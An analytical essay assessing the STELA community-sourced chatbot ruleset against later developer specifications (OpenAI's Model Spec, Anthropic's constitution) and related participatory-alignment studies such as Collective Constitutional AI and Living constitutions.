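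OpenAI has revised its Model Spec many times since. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. At OpenAI, at least, the developer's rules now include impartiality, which they previously lacked. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a news report from Taiwan. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like.

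The contrast over uncertainty has also faded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and that care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. This kind of care is close to what STELA's participants meant by consideration. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has similar aims. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "calibrated" among the constitution's honesty standards, meaning that Claude's confidence should match the evidence. Anthropic also says it wants Claude to show nuance and sensitivity where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement.

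OpenAI has moved in a different direction from STELA on assumptions about users. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) let a model set aside its weakest defaults without an explicit request, based on "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". The 2026 version keeps this arrangement and adds a section on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. According to the AI commentator Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should adapt to the information it has about a user but should not overgeneralise, override the details of a request or give away private information. STELA's rule on assumptions would forbid much of this. But STELA's participants were judging short exchanges with a chatbot that had no other information about the user. They might have accepted some inferences from a chatbot that remembered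 months of conversation, or found them more intrusive.

Developers still give much more attention than the STELA ruleset does to catastrophic harm, human rights and human control of AI. OpenAI's 2025 document set red lines on weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and privacy, and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged. Azar notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic's fixed prohibitions include one on helping with biological weapons. The gap on human control has widened since the 2024 comparison, in which only Claude's list had any Deferential labels. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Model Spec now has a section on human oversight too, under which the model should reveal its errors and must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

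There is no sign that STELA caused the similarities between its rules and the newer ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute several changes in September 2025, including some to the part of the Model Spec on seeking the truth, to public input that the company gathered itself. The documents also describe intended behavior, which may not match what the models do. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

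The examples also differ. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help a model or a reader decide what to do in difficult cases. Bergman and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous dialogues, and they propose adding participants' reasons to the guidelines that developers give human raters.

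## How strong is the case for involving affected communities?

Bergman and colleagues argue that language models harm marginalised groups disproportionately, yet developers seldom consult these groups. In their view, people who live with that harm know things about it that developers miss, and a moderated discussion brings out their knowledge better than a vote or a survey. They conclude that rules drawn from such discussions should produce chatbots that are fairer or have a better claim to legitimacy.

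Fairness and legitimacy need different evidence. Researchers can measure a chatbot's behaviour to see whether it treats people fairly. The legitimacy of its rules depends on who chose them and how, and a legitimate process could still produce a worse chatbot. The STELA team calls community involvement "intrinsically valuable", which could be true even if no model improved, and also says it can produce specific, nuanced rules that other methods miss.

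### Do affected people know things that developers miss?

In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) describe an informal focus group in Kolkata where they asked teachers to try ChatGPT on a practical task. The teachers chose to have it write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but the teachers didn't mind them. One teacher worried instead that if ChatGPT produced similar questions across India, students would learn to predict them. Moats and Ganguly attribute their wrong guess to their academic background.

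This supports STELA's premise but counts against part of its design. Bergman's team had chosen hostile speech as the subject, so participants had little chance to say that something else mattered more.

A general sample of the public can also notice what developers leave out. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on rules for an Anthropic chatbot. One resulting principle favours responses that are accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. Anthropic's own list discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility. Some participants may well have been disabled, but the researchers hadn't recruited them for that reason.

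### Does discussion work better than voting?

Huang's team ran the vote on a version of Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275, and cast 38,252 votes. In a simple majority vote, a large group could have overruled a small one, so the researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". Software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. The researchers then estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities:

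group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723 for the final list. If everyone in one group agrees but only 30% of the other does, the score is 0.3, however large the first group is.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, since a statement needed support in both groups, but the groups were blocs of opinion rather than communities. The survey company's tools didn't cover race, and the researchers chose not to break votes down by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone. If Southeast Asian Americans had shared an objection, they would probably have been scattered across both blocs, and their votes would barely have changed either probability.

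Moats and Ganguly make a similar criticism of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, a 2023 programme that gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. OpenAI required at least 500 participants in each experiment, and most teams used representative samples. Moats and Ganguly argue that small groups remain marginal in such exercises because larger blocs outvote them. Only one team sought out groups that a representative sample might miss: people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South.

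Yet voting led to much the same main finding as STELA's discussions. Huang and colleagues found that the public's principles emphasised objectivity and impartiality far more than Anthropic's did, and impartiality was also the most common theme in STELA's rules. But the votes didn't show people's reasons. Huang and colleagues suggest that participants might have given more considered answers if they had talked to one another and seen examples of a model's behaviour. They also warn that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

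STELA's participants talked to one another and judged examples. Bergman and colleagues want human raters to see the reasons participants gave, because earlier research found that raters often interpret generic rules differently. Discussion therefore looks more useful for explaining rules than for discovering them, at least when most people want the same rule. It may be the better way to discover what matters to a small community, but neither team tried both methods on the same people.

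### Do the rules make better chatbots?

Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on their rules, and they say it "remains to be seen" whether rules developed with communities reduce harm more effectively than developers' rules.

Huang's team did train a model on the public's principles, and a second on the list that Anthropic used for Claude. Everything else about the training was the same. The team then tested both models for social bias by checking whether they fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The two models did almost equally well on language understanding (72.3% and 72.4%) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%).

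People who chatted with the models found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A gap of that size means one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better, but the gap is small either way.

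These results show that consulting the public can improve a model on at least one measure without obviously making it worse in other ways. But a model learns from the wording of a principle, regardless of who proposed it. Anthropic's staff could have written "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible" themselves. Consultation helped by producing principles they had left out.

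That is encouraging for STELA, whose rules also stress impartiality and forbid guesses about users. A model trained on them might do well on the same bias test. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that automated tests may miss the harm they are meant to detect, and a good score wouldn't show that a chatbot had stopped giving the kinds of answers STELA's participants disliked. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained this way follow specific principles.

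Fine-tuning may also be too late a stage to involve people. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel presented STELA at a Stanford workshop. The organisers' report, *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* (McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society), records a concern that fine-tuning may not remove biases a model has already acquired.

A larger experiment complicates the idea that a marginalised group's views will make a model safer. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants scored responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on different groups' ratings and repeated the experiment with seven base models.

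The choice of raters changed the models' behaviour. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and the gap between models trained on liberal and conservative participants' ratings was about the same.

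Black participants tended to rate responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, which may explain why Black participants' ratings changed the models less. But the final scores came from a single AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. If Black and White participants mean different things by emotional awareness, one judge's scores can't show which group's model is better. Anyone who tests STELA's rules will face the same problem, and a community might reasonably want to choose its own measure of success.

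Ali and colleagues studied ratings, not written rules, so their results don't apply directly to STELA. Their findings on disagreement may matter more. People gave conflicting ratings in about 85% of cases, and agreement was low even within groups. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many women or African Americans could therefore disagree with a rule attributed to their group.

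Discarding that dissent also made training less effective. Models trained on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.158 for models trained on majority votes and 0.039 for those trained only on unanimous ratings. The extra examples from keeping every rating may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because models trained on average ratings cut toxicity by 0.229 even though averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per response.

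### Is involvement valuable in itself?

Because there is so little evidence about model behaviour, the case for STELA depends heavily on the claim that involving communities is valuable in itself. A 2020 paper by Gabriel, which Huang and colleagues cite, offers one argument for this claim. Gabriel argues that because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that are widely held to be fair, using a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People may then accept a result they would not have chosen.

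This argument supports an equal vote more than it supports STELA's approach. Bergman's team consulted only four groups, which would be an odd way to make a final decision for everyone but makes more sense as a correction to other processes. Moats and Ganguly defend selective consultation on this ground, arguing that a statistically unrepresentative group can still fill a gap in political representation.

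Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object that participants in STELA and similar projects only supply input and have no power over the resulting model. They do credit STELA with what seems to have been a well-paid experience that gave participants room for debate and self-expression. The pay was good by the standards of similar research, at $75 an hour compared with $17 in the study by Soni and colleagues.

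The public vote produced a list that shared only about half its ideas with Anthropic's, by Huang and colleagues' count. Critics point out that Anthropic still adopted just one of the public's principles in its later models, according to Peter and Devlin. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris, a speaker at a civic technology conference, who made the complaint more bluntly by calling exercises with nothing at stake "market research".

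This is a serious problem for the claim of intrinsic value. Being heard may be worth something to STELA's participants, but they had no share in a decision because no developer had promised to act on what they said. Peter and Devlin also cite a warning that such exercises can lend companies political legitimacy while the companies keep control.

Peter and Devlin also criticise Bergman and colleagues for writing general rules without saying what the chatbot was for. One rule was that it "should not pretend to know the user personally". That suits a chatbot that explains an election, but it would spoil a video game in which a character is supposed to be the player's old friend. Peter and Devlin further object that the researchers combined everyone's input into one list, which left little room for conflicting views. Ali and colleagues' findings give some support to this last objection.

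The complaint about context is fair, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot needs some default rules. Bergman and colleagues ask whether developers should fine-tune models to the values of each place where people use them, but leave the question open.

Moats and Ganguly identify several assumptions behind OpenAI's programme, and STELA shares some of them. Bergman's team rejected the idea that participants must be numerous and represent the whole population, and didn't ask them for a consensus. But the team kept the assumptions that people should discuss a general-purpose model and that the result should be a set of principles. Moats and Ganguly worry that principles broad enough for everyone to accept may be too vague to use. One of their examples is "The wisdom of elders is important", which might appeal to both Republicans and Democrats but gives a chatbot little guidance. STELA's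 rules are mostly more specific.

Peter and Devlin think no form of participation is best everywhere, so they don't conclude that communities should always be in charge. For a chatbot that advises voters, they favour some central oversight, since a separate chatbot for each party could create echo chambers. For game characters, they would let communities train models of how they are portrayed, license those models to studios and withdraw them if a story is disrespectful. On this view, STELA's consultative approach could be right for some uses, but the researchers would first have to say which.

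### Who decides when rules conflict?

Bergman and colleagues say their approach defers to participants over experts and researchers, but they also write that "individuals do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences". If a community's rules conflict with human rights or the law, they think deferring to experts may be necessary to correct them.

The two positions are hard to reconcile, though the exception has a good reason. Human rights exist partly to protect people from what others want, including others in their own community. But participants then have authority only until an expert objects, and the STELA paper doesn't say who would choose the experts or decide that a conflict exists. In practice, the developer probably would. For conflicts between communities, the paper suggests going back to the people concerned, deferring to other stakeholders, or both. Huang and colleagues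 let the model make the trade-offs, and they acknowledge that such choices need much more human input.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose recording some conflicts instead of resolving them. They want public bodies that build national AI models to keep revising the models' rules with help from citizens. A deliberative body would give each rule one of three labels:

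| Label | When it applies | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Discussion has produced agreement, or the rule protects a basic commitment such as human rights | One wording |
| Contested | Informed people still disagree about values, and the disagreement follows social groups | A main wording and one or more minority wordings, with equal standing |
| Underdetermined | The answer depends on where or how people use the model, as when national laws conflict | A deliberate gap, for others to fill later |

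This would remove some of the tension in STELA's position. Participants would know from the start that human rights were not negotiable, so no expert would have to overrule them afterwards. The document could also preserve minority views. If the women in STELA had still preferred their milder rule on assumptions after hearing the case for the merged one, the document could have included both. Beltoft and colleagues do not settle what a model should do with a contested rule. The model could present several views, follow the main wording by default, or refer the matter to a person.

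The researchers tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens. In at least 95% of runs, harmful rules made up no more than a tenth of the document unless more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. But the researchers assumed that every developer acted in good faith. When at least three-quarters of citizens were malicious, cutting the developers' share of seats from a half to a quarter lowered the typical proportion of harmless rules from 58% to zero.

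This leaves out much of the problem STELA addresses, since well-meaning developers may still hold different values from the people their products affect. The simulation also had no separate communities, so it can't show whether a committee would treat a small group's dissent fairly.

### What have later researchers changed, and has anyone used the rules?

Soni and colleagues address some of the objections to STELA by starting with a particular use, a history assistant for high-school students. Their participants also had more control over the result than STELA's did. After labelling the model's behaviour, they met to agree on the most important qualities, define them and rank them. Each person then privately rated how far they agreed with the group's definitions, so the researchers had a record of dissent, which STELA's list lacks.

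The MIT students ended up with six qualities and the Indian professionals with eleven. Both groups wanted the model to give sources for its claims and consider different perspectives on history. The Indian group also wanted it to challenge a false premise in a question. The students wanted it to admit what it doesn't know, much as STELA's participants had. This also suggests that people outside marginalised groups share some of the preferences in STELA's rules.

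The added control took time. Some of the Indian participants said they had too little time to reach a consensus, and technical problems had cut their session short. Soni and colleagues did not train a model on the results, so their participants had no more influence over a working chatbot than STELA's did.

No public record has turned up of any developer, including Google DeepMind, adopting STELA's rules, and the later papers that discuss the method don't mention any adoption. The Stanford workshop report says only that developers "could" incorporate the rules into fine-tuning or deployment. Developers sometimes borrow published rules, however. According to Beltoft and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 list for Claude drew on all of DeepMind's Sparrow rules except those on human-like behaviour and on advice about sensitive subjects.

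Developers may now find it harder to borrow STELA's rules. Beltoft and colleagues criticise Claude's current constitution because its parts depend closely on one another and its justifications come from within Anthropic, whereas the 2023 list drew on outside sources. A developer could easily have added STELA's 38 short rules to a list like the 2023 one. In a document that explains its values at length, the participants' reasons would probably be more useful than the rules.
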